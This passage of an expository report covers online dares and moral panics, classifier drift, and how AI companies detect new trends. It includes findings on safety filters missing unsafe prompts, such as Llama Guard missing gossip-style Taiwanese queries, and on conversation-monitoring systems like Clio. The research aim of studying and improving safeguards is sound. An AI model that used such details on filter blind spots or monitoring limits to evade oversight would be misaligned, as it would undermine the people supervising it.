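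The lack of a real culprit may have helped the Momo story spread. In an introduction to the 2002 edition of his book, Cohen wrote that a successful panic needs an enemy with little power to reply, a victim with whom the public can identify, and a belief that the problem goes well beyond the single case. He was explaining why the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager killed by white youths in London in 1993, had not set off a full moral panic. Public attention moved from the victim to the police, who could defend themselves and had newspapers on their side. Momo's supposed controller did not exist and so could not reply, and any parent could imagine their own child as the victim.

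### Poisoned Halloween sweets

Some exaggerated fears return every year. Snopes' *When Halloween Became America’s Most Dangerous Holiday* (2019) traced the American fear of poisoned Halloween sweets to a New York Times article of 28 October 1970. The writer, Judy Klemesrud, mentioned two unconfirmed incidents and wondered whether a kindly neighbour's apple might contain a razor blade. Some readers took her questions as fact.

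As a graduate student, the sociologist Joel Best began to doubt the story that strangers poison Halloween treats, and he later worked out how to test it. He reasoned that a stranger killing a child this way would be major news, so he went through everything the Chicago Tribune, the Los Angeles Times and The New York Times had printed about Halloween over 25 years. He could not find one child killed or seriously injured by a contaminated treat from trick-or-treating.

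The published search, which also covered the Fresno Bee, found 76 lesser incidents reported in newspapers between 1958 and 1984, or fewer than three a year, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). By 1988 the count was 78 cases and two deaths, and Best told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that almost all the cases had turned out to be pranks. His plausible explanation was that children hear the warnings too, and that a child who "finds" a pin in a chocolate bar gets attention from parents and perhaps from police and reporters.

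*Halloween Sadism* (Best, 2008) lists every child's death Best knew of that people first blamed on a stranger's treats. Follow-up reports gave another explanation each time. The Gainesville Times put the number at five. One boy died from his uncle's heroin. Another died in 1974 after his father put cyanide in his sweets to collect life insurance.

Best's method is strong for deaths, because newspapers would very likely report the murder of a trick-or-treater. All three of his big-city papers covered the father's crime, although it happened in Texas. Their coverage is weaker evidence about small cuts or upset stomachs, which might never reach a reporter. Best says he cannot prove that no stranger has ever poisoned a child this way, only that it is not common.

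His findings have not ended the fear. In a 2011 poll, 24% of parents with young children said they worried about poisoned treats. Many hospitals have offered to X-ray sweets, and shopping malls invite children to collect them from shops instead of houses. Parents find these precautions reassuring because no child who takes part gets poisoned, but the same would be true without them. Meanwhile, more child pedestrians die on Halloween than on any other day of the year, according to WNYC's *Why the urban legend of contaminated Halloween candy won't disappear* (2023).

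Cohen's account, which emphasizes newspapers, does not fit this case very well. Best told the Gainesville Times that the legend spreads mainly by word of mouth, and that the news media had reported little because there was little to report. The 1970 article may have started the scare, but parents and children could keep it going themselves.

### When people act out a legend

A false story can also prompt someone to act it out. The folklorists Linda Dégh and Andrew Vázsonyi called acting out a legend "ostension", and argued that "fact can become narrative and narrative can become fact". The Wikipedia article *Ostension (folklore)* gives their example of a person who really does poison a child's Halloween sweets, though such crimes are rare.

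The Texas father came close to this. Best presumes that he expected the police to blame one of the many poisoners he had heard about. If so, he used the legend as cover, and it contributed to a child's death even though the strangers it describes did not exist. Children who plant pins in their own sweets also act out the story, but as a hoax, which folklorists call pseudo-ostension.

In quasi-ostension, people use a legend they already know to explain an ambiguous event, though nobody has acted the legend out. For example, they might mistake an ordinary murder for a cult sacrifice. Some of the reporting on the boy in Yonkers who choked on a doughnut looks like quasi-ostension, because it treated an accident with many possible causes as the result of a dare.

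Ostension, the acting out of a legend, is hard to prove in a particular case because an investigator has to show that the person knew the story and was following it. But because it can happen, a company may not be able to rely indefinitely on a finding that a challenge is a hoax. Once millions of people have heard that a hidden stranger sets children a series of tasks, someone may decide to become that stranger. The original story would still be false, but a child describing such contact could be telling the truth.

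### Objections to the idea of a moral panic

Critics have attacked disproportion most often, because it requires comparing the size of a reaction with the size of a threat. They ask what unit could measure both, and why a sociologist's estimate of the threat should count for more than anyone else's. Cohen accepted that statistics cannot show how much distress a community ought to feel about a crime, but he held that they can refute some claims. For example, he wrote that a politician who says a country is being "flooded" with fraudulent asylum applications is exaggerating if it receives about 200 a year.

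Calling a warning a moral panic is justified only when somebody has the figures. Nobody had a national count for the choking game until 2008, so anyone who called the warnings about it a moral panic before then would have been guessing.

Goode offered another defence of the concept of moral panic in an article on the alarm over LSD in the 1960s. He thought the stereotypes, sensational anecdotes and bogus claims in that reaction were reason enough to keep the concept. Looking for these features is useful in judging a new scare, because a reporter can check an anecdote without knowing the total number of injuries. A false anecdote shows that some of the coverage is unreliable, but the danger could still be serious.

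People can also use the label "panic" to dismiss real harm. Leah Betts, aged 18, died in November 1995 after taking an ecstasy tablet, and British newspapers ran headlines warning parents that their child could be next. Liberal commentators attacked the coverage as a panic. Other critics objected that this response was as simple as the coverage itself. Murji shared much of the distaste for exaggerated drug stories but declined to write another piece rubbishing the media.

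Cohen said that something can be real and still be the object of a moral panic. He also thought sociologists should expose reactions that are too weak, and he distinguished several ways people deny a problem. They may say that nothing happened, that it was something else, or that it did not matter much. A chatbot that has learned to call scary stories moral panics could give a frightened child any of these answers.

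In *Rethinking 'Moral Panic' for Multi-Mediated Social Worlds*, McRobbie and Thornton (1995) argued that Cohen's model assumes a single press speaking to a single society. By the 1990s Britain had many more magazines and pressure groups, so the people under attack could answer back, and some wanted the attention. In January 1988 a record company released an album of acid house, a new kind of dance music, and predicted in the sleeve notes that the music would be among the most controversial sounds of the year. Music magazines spent months writing about ecstasy in clubs and predicting a tabloid outcry, which came in September. The government and police had tried to ignore the subject for as long as they could.

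In this case publicity was the aim, and the supposed guardians of morality were among the last to join in. Someone who posts a dare to gain followers may likewise welcome a school's condemnation for the publicity it brings. Cohen agreed that the theory needed to catch up with newer media, but he rejected McRobbie and Thornton's claim that panics had become a daily event, because he thought a permanent panic was a contradiction in terms.

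Their objection is persuasive about how an alarm starts, since the Momo scare in Britain began with a post on a local Facebook page. But many sources can express the same opinion. Schools, police forces and newspapers all repeated much the same warning about Momo, so for several days readers had the impression that everyone agreed.

### Why the same fears return

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Many parents today would welcome a child listening to a radio play. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) compares fears like Preston's with current ones about phones and social media, and argues that both follow the same four stages.

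When a new technology becomes popular with children, adults blame it for social changes that already worry them. Politicians gain from taking up the issue, but leave scientists to find a solution. The scientists treat the technology as unlike anything before it, so they have no good theory to start from and repeat much of the work done on earlier technologies. Before they have reliable answers, another technology arrives and everyone moves on to it.

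Orben thinks that the concept of moral panic explains why the public becomes worried but leaves out much of what politicians and scientists contribute. In the case of television, a US task force called violent programmes a major contributor to violent behaviour, even though important earlier research had found that television did not make children more aggressive. Once there was enough pressure to act, evidence did little to calm the debate.

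The cycle also helps explain why an old danger can look new. For example, a reporter who knows the choking game only as the "blackout challenge" may write about TikTok and miss what doctors already know about strangulation. But mistaken fears about radio do not show that a particular fear about TikTok is mistaken, so each claim about injuries still needs its own evidence.

### Why many alarmed articles can be weak evidence

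A language model learns by predicting text, so a claim that appears in a thousand articles generally influences it more than a claim that appears in one. That extra influence is justified only if the journalists who wrote the articles investigated the claim separately instead of copying one another.

The difference can be large. Suppose that a new challenge has a 10% chance of being real, and that an independent report is three times as likely to appear if the challenge is real as if it is not. These numbers are invented. In odds form, the calculation is:

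odds after the reports = odds before × 3ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of independent reports. The starting odds are 1 to 9. One report raises them to 3 to 9, a 25% chance, and five independent reports raise them to 27 to 1, about 96%. But if five journalists all rewrite the same Facebook post, *k* is still one and the chance stays at 25%.

Cohen quotes a 1968 example in which the source was a photograph. After several days of disorder in York, Pennsylvania, The Washington Post and The Baltimore Sun both printed a picture of a motorcyclist with a rifle across his back, with captions that made him look like a sniper. He was in fact a sixteen-year-old on his way to hunt groundhogs. Someone who read both newspapers had no more evidence of a sniper than someone who read only one.

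Developers remove duplicate pages from training data, but this mainly catches identical or nearly identical text. A journalist who rewrites another outlet's story produces a new page with no new evidence. The same can happen with official warnings. If a police force repeats a school's post and a newspaper quotes the police, the claim has two respectable sources even though no one has checked it.

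Corrections tend to be fewer and to come late, so they do not balance this out. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered James Bulger, a two-year-old, near Liverpool, and the trial judge said he suspected that violent films might be part of the explanation. Newspapers linked the crime to the horror film *Child's Play 3*, reporting that one boy's father had rented it. Scotland's largest chain of video shops burned its copies. Four months later a senior police officer revealed that checks on the families' homes and rental records showed that the boys had seen neither that film nor anything like it. A model with a training cutoff during those four months would have learned only the accusation.

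Articles that debunk a scare can also all rely on one source. Every October, reporters writing about Halloween safety look up the previous year's coverage, find Best's name and call him, and he has given essentially the same interview for decades. Hundreds of newspapers have carried his conclusion, but a model should accept it because Best searched the records and anyone can repeat the search. Each additional interview adds almost no evidence.

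## How much do models miss when language and behaviour change?

Drift is a change over time in language or behaviour that makes a model trained on older data less accurate. It can come from a dare with a new name or an old word that people start using as an insult. Most measurements of drift come from hate speech, where researchers have large collections of dated and labelled posts. These measurements are a reasonable guide to how models handle unfamiliar words, but less so for unfamiliar acts.

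### Six years of Reddit posts

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 3,000 English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, which people had labelled as hateful or not. Each model had to classify a post as "respectful" or "toxic" without seeing any examples first. The team calculated F1 for each year, separately for hateful and harmless posts.

Most models got worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues think models rely too heavily on older meanings of words. For example, "gammon" used to mean only ham and is now also a political insult.

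Most of GPT-4o's decline occurred because hateful posts became rarer in the sample. The small model FLAN-T5-small never correctly flagged a hateful post, and its scores are consistent with labelling every post respectful. Its F1 on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. For a model that labels every post respectful, this F1 is 2*h* ÷ (1 + *h*), where *h* is the share of posts that are harmless, so it can rise only if that share rises. This formula gives the first row of the table, and combining that row with GPT-4o's two F1 scores for each year gives the last three.

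| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful share of the posts | 50% | 29% |
| GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Its recall | 81% | 81% |
| Its precision | 72% | 48% |
| Harmless posts it wrongly flagged | 31% | 36% |

GPT-4o caught about the same share of hateful posts in 2022 as in 2017. If its recall and false alarm rate had both stayed at their 2017 levels, the change in the sample alone would have lowered F1 to about 0.63, accounting for four-fifths of the actual fall. The extra false alarms may reflect drift or a change in what people were discussing.

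The experiment is also a poor test of what happens after a training cutoff. GPT-4o's cutoff was October 2023, later than every post. GPT-3.5-turbo had the earliest cutoff listed, September 2021, so it should have done worse on posts from 2022. Its F1 on hateful posts fell by 0.03 between 2021 and 2022, but GPT-4o's fell by the same amount, so the drop is not good evidence of a cutoff effect.

### Replacing one word

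In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences in which a new word or phrase replaced an old one with the same meaning. Some of the new words were blends such as "doomscrolling", and others were existing words with a new sense, such as "ice" for petrol and diesel vehicles. Both sentences in a pair mean the same thing, so they should get the same label.

Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. FLAN-T5-large was the worst, at 16%, while GPT-4o changed its label in 9.4%. Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, changed its label in only 2.9% and had the best F1 score overall. A few models never changed their label, but mostly because they gave every sentence the same one.

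The sentence pairs show more clearly than the yearly scores that a new word can mislead a model, because only that word differs within each pair. But the words date from 2020 to 2023, with only about eight pairs from 2023, so nearly all of them could have been in GPT-4o's training data. GPT-4o did no worse on newer words, with a rate of 10% for words from 2020, 8% for 2021 and 9% for 2022. The words may mislead it because they are rare, whatever their age. The scores also imply that only about 6% of the sentences were hateful, or roughly 20 pairs, which is too few to show how often a new word hides something harmful.

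### Do fixed tests hide the problem?

The main conclusion of *Hatevolution* is that a good score on a fixed hate-speech test does not predict a good score on a test that accounts for time. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the 20 models on four fixed tests and on their own two experiments, then compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient. The coefficient is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Seven of the eight coefficients were negative, the lowest being −0.31, and the eighth was 0.19. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the published results are compatible with no relationship.

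The coefficients also do not match the F1 scores published in the same paper. Ranking the models by those scores gives a positive coefficient in all eight comparisons, from about 0.57 to 0.75. For the fixed test HateCheck and the Reddit posts, the coefficient is 0.70, not the −0.27 given in the paper. The paper's calculation is probably wrong, unless the team ranked the models in a way the paper does not describe. If so, models that did well on the fixed tests also tended to do well on the dated ones. This would not show that fixed tests are sufficient for new dangers, because the dated tests contained little that was new to the models.

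### How older classifiers aged

Earlier studies trained classifiers on old posts and tested them on later ones, which is closer to how a filter works once it is in use. In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) trained two classifiers on Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma from 2015 to 2017, then tested them on tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over those six months, F1 on hateful tweets fell by 0.23 for AlBERTo, an Italian language model, and by 0.28 for the simpler classifier.

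The subjects of the tweets changed quickly. In January 2019 the main one was the Sea-Watch, a rescue ship that the Italian government had refused to let into its ports. Training on recent months reduced the losses, while adding the older tweets back made AlBERTo worse. Florio and colleagues estimated that its training data should be no more than about six months older than the posts it classifies. But hateful tweets also became less common over the test period, and precision fell while recall tended to rise. Some of the decline may therefore have the same cause as GPT-4o's.

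Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They split five datasets once at random and once by date. The date split used the oldest 70% of posts for training and the newest 15% for testing. The share of abusive posts was the same in both splits, so it could not explain a difference in results between them.

On English tweets from 2013 to 2016, a standard classifier's F1 was 83.3 when the data was split at random and 66.3 when it was split by date. A second version, already trained on 11 other hate-speech datasets, lost less overall, but its recall on abusive tweets fell from 84% to 40%, while its precision rose slightly.

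The arrival of a new subject mattered more than the length of time. A Chinese dataset covering eight years showed a drop of only 0.7 points. In the English dataset, many of the later abusive tweets attacked contestants on an Australian cooking programme, *My Kitchen Rules*, which hardly appeared in the training portion. The classifiers missed insults aimed at a contestant named Kat, but tended to catch them if the tweet also contained a word such as "girls". The dataset's creators had used the show as one of their search terms, so the dataset probably exaggerates how fast ordinary abuse changes.

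It may still be a fair guide to dares, because a new dare also appears suddenly, under a name the classifier has never seen. The fall in recall from 84% to 40% is the clearest sign in these studies of how much a fixed classifier can lose, though it comes from one dataset and from models much smaller than today's. Jin and colleagues also tried a larger language model, OpenAssistant, without training it on the tweets, and found no drop. That result is weak evidence about unknown subjects, because OpenAssistant's developers trained it years after the tweets were written.

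### Old words and local slang

Some words gain a hateful meaning while keeping their ordinary one. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) produced a list of 19 such words from more than 20,000 candidates. They give "snowflake" as an example of a word with both meanings. A filter will miss the insult if it recognises only the weather term, and will block weather reports if it bans the word. The list does not show how often models make either mistake. A dare named after a toy or a medicine creates the same difficulty.

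Some error rates are available for local slang. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on 665 prompts from Taiwan, 133 of them unsafe. The classifier missed 58 of the unsafe prompts, or 44%. About 69% of the missed prompts used a gossipy style of question, common on Taiwanese forums, that phrases an insult as a request for information.

After training on about 16,000 local examples, the same classifier caught 94% of the unsafe prompts, up from 56%, and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the safe ones, down from 2.6%. A version that used only about 1,100 examples did nearly as well. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training examples, so the improvement in everyday use would probably be smaller.

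Chu and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar idiom, not of time. The gossip format could be years old and still be rare in Llama Guard's training data. Their result suggests that a classifier can fail on language that is familiar to the people using it. Teenagers' slang would be a more relevant test for online dares, but none of these studies examined it.

### Can a model tell that its knowledge is out of date?

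A company that knew when a model was relying on old information could reduce the harm from drift by making the model search or add a warning. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of this reliance inside six fairly small open models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They asked 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned something in a given year. They used dated records from Wikidata, a public database, to check whether the answer had changed since each model's cutoff.

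While a model writes an answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate classifier that reads them. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(out of date) = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

Here **h** is the list of activations at the start of the answer, **w** is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Elbadry and colleagues set the weights using facts whose status they knew, then tested the probe on other facts. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have scored well just by detecting the year in the question.

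They measured success as the chance that a randomly chosen outdated fact scores higher than a randomly chosen current one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95. Methods based on the model's confidence, or on internal signs that an answer is correct, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is outdated, because the model did learn the outdated answer. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2's answer was Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. Asking again does not help much, since the model tends to repeat the same name. Outdated answers were somewhat less confident than correct ones on average, but 31% were more confident than the typical correct answer. A warning set to appear only at high uncertainty missed 55% of the outdated answers.

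The models also seem to make little use of the signal the probe detects. Removing it from Llama 2 changed none of 300 answers. A company would therefore need to run a probe itself rather than rely on the model to mention that its knowledge might be out of date.

It is unclear what the probe detects, since no model's training data could show that a coach lost his job after the training ended. Further experiments suggested that the signal reflects competition between several possible names. In another check, the team asked pairs of models the same questions, choosing models whose training cutoffs fell on either side of a change. The older model's probe gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. However, each model had its own probe, which might have learned which years count as late for that model.

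Such a probe would probably be of limited use for a new dare, because it detects outdated answers and a dare invented last week doesn't have one. It might help with an outdated belief, such as the belief that a certain challenge is only a hoax, but Elbadry and colleagues tested only facts with one clear answer. They also leave open whether the method works on the largest models.

### The missing test

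There appears to be no published test of how models respond to dangerous challenges that emerged after their training cutoff. The nearest equivalent, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), follows a safety filter that the security company Sangfor put into service on 30 March 2026. By the end of June, monitoring of live traffic had revealed three kinds of harm that the filter did not cover: false claims about territory, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and help with gambling. Gaps can evidently show up within three months, although the harms themselves were not new.

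Other safety tests draw on different material. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) added 21 risks to an older benchmark, all from regulations of 2024 to 2026. *CAREBench* (2026) covers child exploitation and over-reliance on chatbots, with prompts that do not come from real use. An example prompt in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) concerns the laundry pod challenge, a dare from 2018 that is old enough for current models to have learned about it in training. *Before the Outrage* (Ollagnier, 2025), a review of more than 49 studies on predicting online abuse, lists drift and a shortage of benchmarks among the field's problems.

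### How to build it

A test of this kind would need a dated list of challenges from before and after a model's cutoff, including new dangerous acts, old dangers with new names, hoaxes and harmless dares. The burns from gel-filled toys, "Beat the Sign" and the "Cat in the Hat" scare all drew official warnings after Claude Fable 5's January 2026 cutoff, so they would suit a test of that model. Because stated cutoffs can be inexact, the researchers should also check what each model knows about ordinary news from the same months.

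For each challenge, testers would write questions from the viewpoint of someone who wants to try it, a worried parent, a teacher and a curious child. Each question would have three versions, one with only the challenge's name, one that only describes the act, and one with both. A model that fails on the name but handles the description lacks information, whereas one that fails on both has a problem with judgement. They should also include some invented names to see whether the model makes up a danger to go with them.

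New challenges might simply be harder than old ones, so the researchers would also need a newer model whose training data covers all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the older model mishandles 30% of questions about challenges after its cutoff and 10% of questions about earlier ones. The newer model's rates for the same two groups are 15% and 8%. The estimated cost of not knowing about the new challenges is then:

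(30 − 10) − (15 − 8) = 13 percentage points

The hardest part may be finding enough challenges. The researchers would need about 140 independent questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 15%. But 20 questions about one challenge are not independent, because a model that doesn't recognise its name may fail most of them. If the correlation between those questions is 0.3, each group needs 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as many questions, or about 940 questions covering 47 challenges. A single year might not produce that many challenges, so the test would probably have to combine several years and countries.

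The researchers should report missed dangers and needless refusals separately, because F1 would change with the mix of questions, as it did for the Reddit posts. They should also give results for each type of challenge, since an average could hide a few badly handled dares. Similarly, *DriftGuard* (2026) found that signs of identity-based harm in online comments had changed even though an overall measure of drift did not flag a change.

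Each model should answer with and without web search, and again with a short note about the trend in its instructions, to show whether search or the note makes up for the missing knowledge. The researchers would have to keep the questions private, because publishing them could let later models learn the answers in training and would introduce some readers to the dares.

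## How can a new trend be noticed early?

If a model has no information about a dare that spread last week, the company that developed it needs another source. Platforms, poison centres, schools and chatbots all receive early signs, but each receives different information.

### What each source picks up first

Platforms often have the earliest signs, because a dare spreads through their own posts. TikTok built a system that alerts its safety staff when rule-breaking posts linked to a hashtag suddenly increase. Evans (2021) reports in *Helping our community stay safe while having fun on TikTok* that the company had extended it to potentially dangerous behaviour by November 2021. Her example was #FoodChallenge, which people mostly use to share recipes. A sudden increase in rule-breaking videos under that hashtag would send staff to look for the cause, while an increase in recipes should not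 raise an alert.

Counting only rule-breaking posts avoids many false alarms, but a person or classifier first has to recognise that a post breaks a rule. A filter that detects only a toy in videos of the NeeDoh challenge would count none of them, however many children joined in. Evans gave no figures for how often the alerts were right.

Searches for a dare's name rise when people have heard of it and want to know more, perhaps because they want to try it or because their child's school sent a letter about it. User reports are slower, since someone has to come across the post first, but that person can explain what is wrong with it, as the parent in the Alexa case did.

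Poison centres learn about injuries, and in the United States their computers send each case to a national database. *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers* (Mowry, Spyker and colleagues, 2015) puts the median upload interval at about eight minutes. *A tale of two systems* reports that medical toxicologists and CDC epidemiologists receive an alert if calls from an area exceed the expected number.

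The eight minutes cover only the upload, and somebody first has to become worried and call. Dasgupta, Davis and colleagues (2012), in *Using Poison Center Exposure Calls to Predict Methadone Poisoning Deaths*, noted that poison centres seemed to hear of only a small proportion of poisoning deaths. A dare that involves no poison, such as speeding through an intersection, will not appear in the centres' data.

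Emergency department records may not mention that an injury came from an online challenge. *A New Spectrum of Self-Injuries* describes a nine-year-old girl who burned her hand with a deodorant spray while copying a TikTok challenge. The doctors treated it as a thermal burn, and nothing about the burn itself would have pointed to the challenge. A hospital that sees one such case has no pattern to report unless other hospitals also record the cause.

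Teachers and helpline staff may hear a dare's name from children before it reaches the news, but they hear false rumours just as early. Parents may report little, because many avoid the subject. In a survey Evans reported, 56% of parents said they would not mention a self-harm hoax unless their teenager mentioned it first. Fact-checkers usually notice a trend later, because they need a claim to check, but they may already have traced the claim to its origin.

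People may also ask a chatbot about a dare before anyone gets hurt. A teenager might ask whether it is safe, and a parent might ask whether it is real. These questions could be a very early sign of a new trend, but they are private.

### The cumulative sum

Most of these sources can produce a daily count, and daily counts go up and down for many ordinary reasons. The cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control, ignores small increases and adds up larger ones until they pass a limit:

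Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here xₜ is today's count, m is the normal daily count, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and Sₜ₋₁ is yesterday's sum. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a quiet month does not delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds a threshold, h.

Suppose a phrase normally appears in 20 posts a day (m = 20), and the company chooses k = 10 and h = 50. The counts below are invented.

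| Day | Posts with the phrase | Posts minus 30 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 48 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 70 | 40 | 58 |
| 5 | 95 | 65 | 123 |

In this example, the alarm comes on day four. Lowering h to 15 moves it to day three, but any single day with more than 45 posts will then set it off. Raising h to 100 delays the alarm to day five, and a single day then needs more than 130 posts to set it off. A lower h gives earlier warning but more false alarms.

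The allowance k determines which slow rises go unnoticed. A steady 35 posts a day adds 5 to the sum each day and triggers the alarm on day eleven. A steady 29 never triggers it, even though the phrase has become 45% more common.

### Burst detection

To use the cumulative sum, somebody has to choose what to count, which is difficult if nobody at the company has heard the dare's name. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) presents a method that can run on every word in a collection and rank them by how sharply their use rose.

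Messages on a topic arrive unevenly, so a rule that flags every short gap between them finds many false bursts and breaks long bursts into pieces. Kleinberg instead imagined a machine that sends messages and has two states, slow and fast. In either state, the gap x until the next message follows an exponential distribution:

f(x) = αe^(−αx)

The rate α is higher in the fast state. Before each message, the machine switches state with probability p. Given the actual gaps, the method looks for the sequence of states with the lowest cost:

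cost = b × ln((1 − p) ÷ p) − Σ ln f(xₜ)

Here b is the number of switches. When p is small, the first term adds a large penalty for each switch, and the second adds one for staying in a state that fits the gaps badly. A single short gap is therefore rarely enough to start a burst, or a single long gap to end it.

Kleinberg's second version works on daily totals and uses the share of posts that contain a word. In the normal state, this share is the average for the whole period, and in the burst state it is s times as high. Each day's penalty is the negative logarithm of the binomial probability of that day's count, given its state. Entering a burst adds a penalty of γ ln n, where n is the number of days and γ is a setting, and leaving one adds no penalty.

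With s = 2, the amount that a day saves by counting as part of a burst is:

saving = r ln 2 − (d − r) ln((1 − a) ÷ (1 − 2a))

Here r is the number of posts with the word that day, d is the number of all posts that day, and a is the word's average share of posts. For a rare word, the expression is close to 0.69r minus the average daily count, so the burst state fits a day better if the word's count is more than about 1.44 times the average.

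Suppose the five days in the table followed 25 days with 20 mentions each, and the platform had 100,000 posts a day. By the end of day three, the average is 21.25 mentions, and the saving is 0.69 × 48 − 21.25, or about 12. With γ = 1, the saving must exceed ln 28, about 3.3, so the method reports a burst that day. With γ = 5, it must exceed about 16.7, so the method reports nothing yet. On day four, the combined saving for days three and four is about 36, so the method with γ = 5 also reports a burst and dates its start to day three.

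Kleinberg tested the daily-total version on the titles of papers from two database conferences between 1975 and 2001. The 30 strongest bursts were nearly all technical terms, such as "object-oriented" and "xml", although the program had no list of important words. But "data" and "base" also showed early bursts, largely because many titles then spelled "database" as two words. Similarly, a burst in a dare's name may only mean that people have renamed an old dare.

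The burst-detection study also analysed complete archives. If a company runs the method every day, the latest burst it detects can shrink or disappear as more data arrives.

### Grouping conversations without reading them

Two people who ask a chatbot about the same dare may not use any of the same words. In 2024 Anthropic described a way to group conversations by meaning. The system in Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), *Clio*, worked in five steps:

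1. A model summarised the topic of each conversation and left out private details.
2. Another model turned each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. A standard algorithm, k-means, put similar embeddings into the same group.
4. A model read samples from each group and wrote a title and description.
5. The system arranged the groups in a hierarchy and displayed them on a map, which staff could colour by features such as growth rate.

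The system also discarded groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removed any group whose description still contained private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the system assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a large company could afford one every day.

The minimum group size protects privacy, but it can also hide a new dare while only a few conversations mention it. Tamkin and colleagues warned that the system could misread slang or miss recent news, and that it was not useful for rare behaviour.

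Anthropic's safety staff used a version of the system without the minimum size or the final privacy check. They could link its results to accounts, and a small authorised team could read conversations flagged for breaking the rules, though most conversations remained unread. Anthropic used this version to look for unexpected harms before the 2024 US election and after it released a model that could operate a computer. Its published examples of abuse were about spam, sexual role-play and resold accounts, so they do not show that the system could detect a dare.

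Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists social media, messaging platforms, hacker forums and unusual spikes in account activity as further sources of warning. These were meant to help the company find people misusing its models, but staff could also watch social media for dares.

By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it on about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody in these studies can read the conversations. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) tells researchers that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and that two runs on the same data produce different groups. A group about a dare may therefore be larger this week than last week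 only because the system grouped the conversations differently.

The guidance recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. A company could therefore use the groups to discover a possible dare, then have a model answer the same yes-or-no question about every conversation and feed the daily totals into the cumulative sum. This would also help when a new threat has no labelled examples, which *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) calls the cold start problem, because language models can supply labels without weeks of human work.

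Google's *Urania* (2025) offers a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which means adding or removing one conversation barely changes the probability of any result. The probability can change by at most a factor of e^ε, where the company sets ε. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied the method to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They kept ε at or below 0.04, which limits the change to about 4%.

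The study found 375 groups linked to viral trends, including one for pictures of people crying with celebrities in convenience stores. But the researchers picked these groups by matching them to trends they already knew from the press, social media and blogs. The result shows that private grouping can detect a trend, but not that it can do so before journalists do.

Stronger privacy can make the results less useful. *CALLIOPE* (2026) reports that grouping methods with formal privacy guarantees often become much less accurate as the privacy limit tightens. It also reports that discarding small groups is not enough protection. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and found that its layers of protection could fail together. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical, and privacy testers at Imperial College London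 could not identify any users from the data Anthropic released.

OpenAI is testing a system for business customers whose data it does not keep. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the system looks for patterns across related interactions, but OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. This could work well for known kinds of misuse, but a new dare may not fit any type. Elsewhere, trained staff assess flagged conversations, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives usage figures, but these cover broad topics such as writing and technical help, which would not reveal a dare.

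Outsiders can do little to check what companies publish about their users. *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel as saying, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

### Why an alarm is not a finding

Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if real dangers are rare. Suppose 5% of sudden rises reflect a real danger, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 rises, 50 are real, and the detector catches 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. Of its 140 alarms, about 32% are correct.

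The absence of an alarm is much more informative than an alarm. Only five of the 860 rises that the detector does not flag (about 0.6%) are real dangers.

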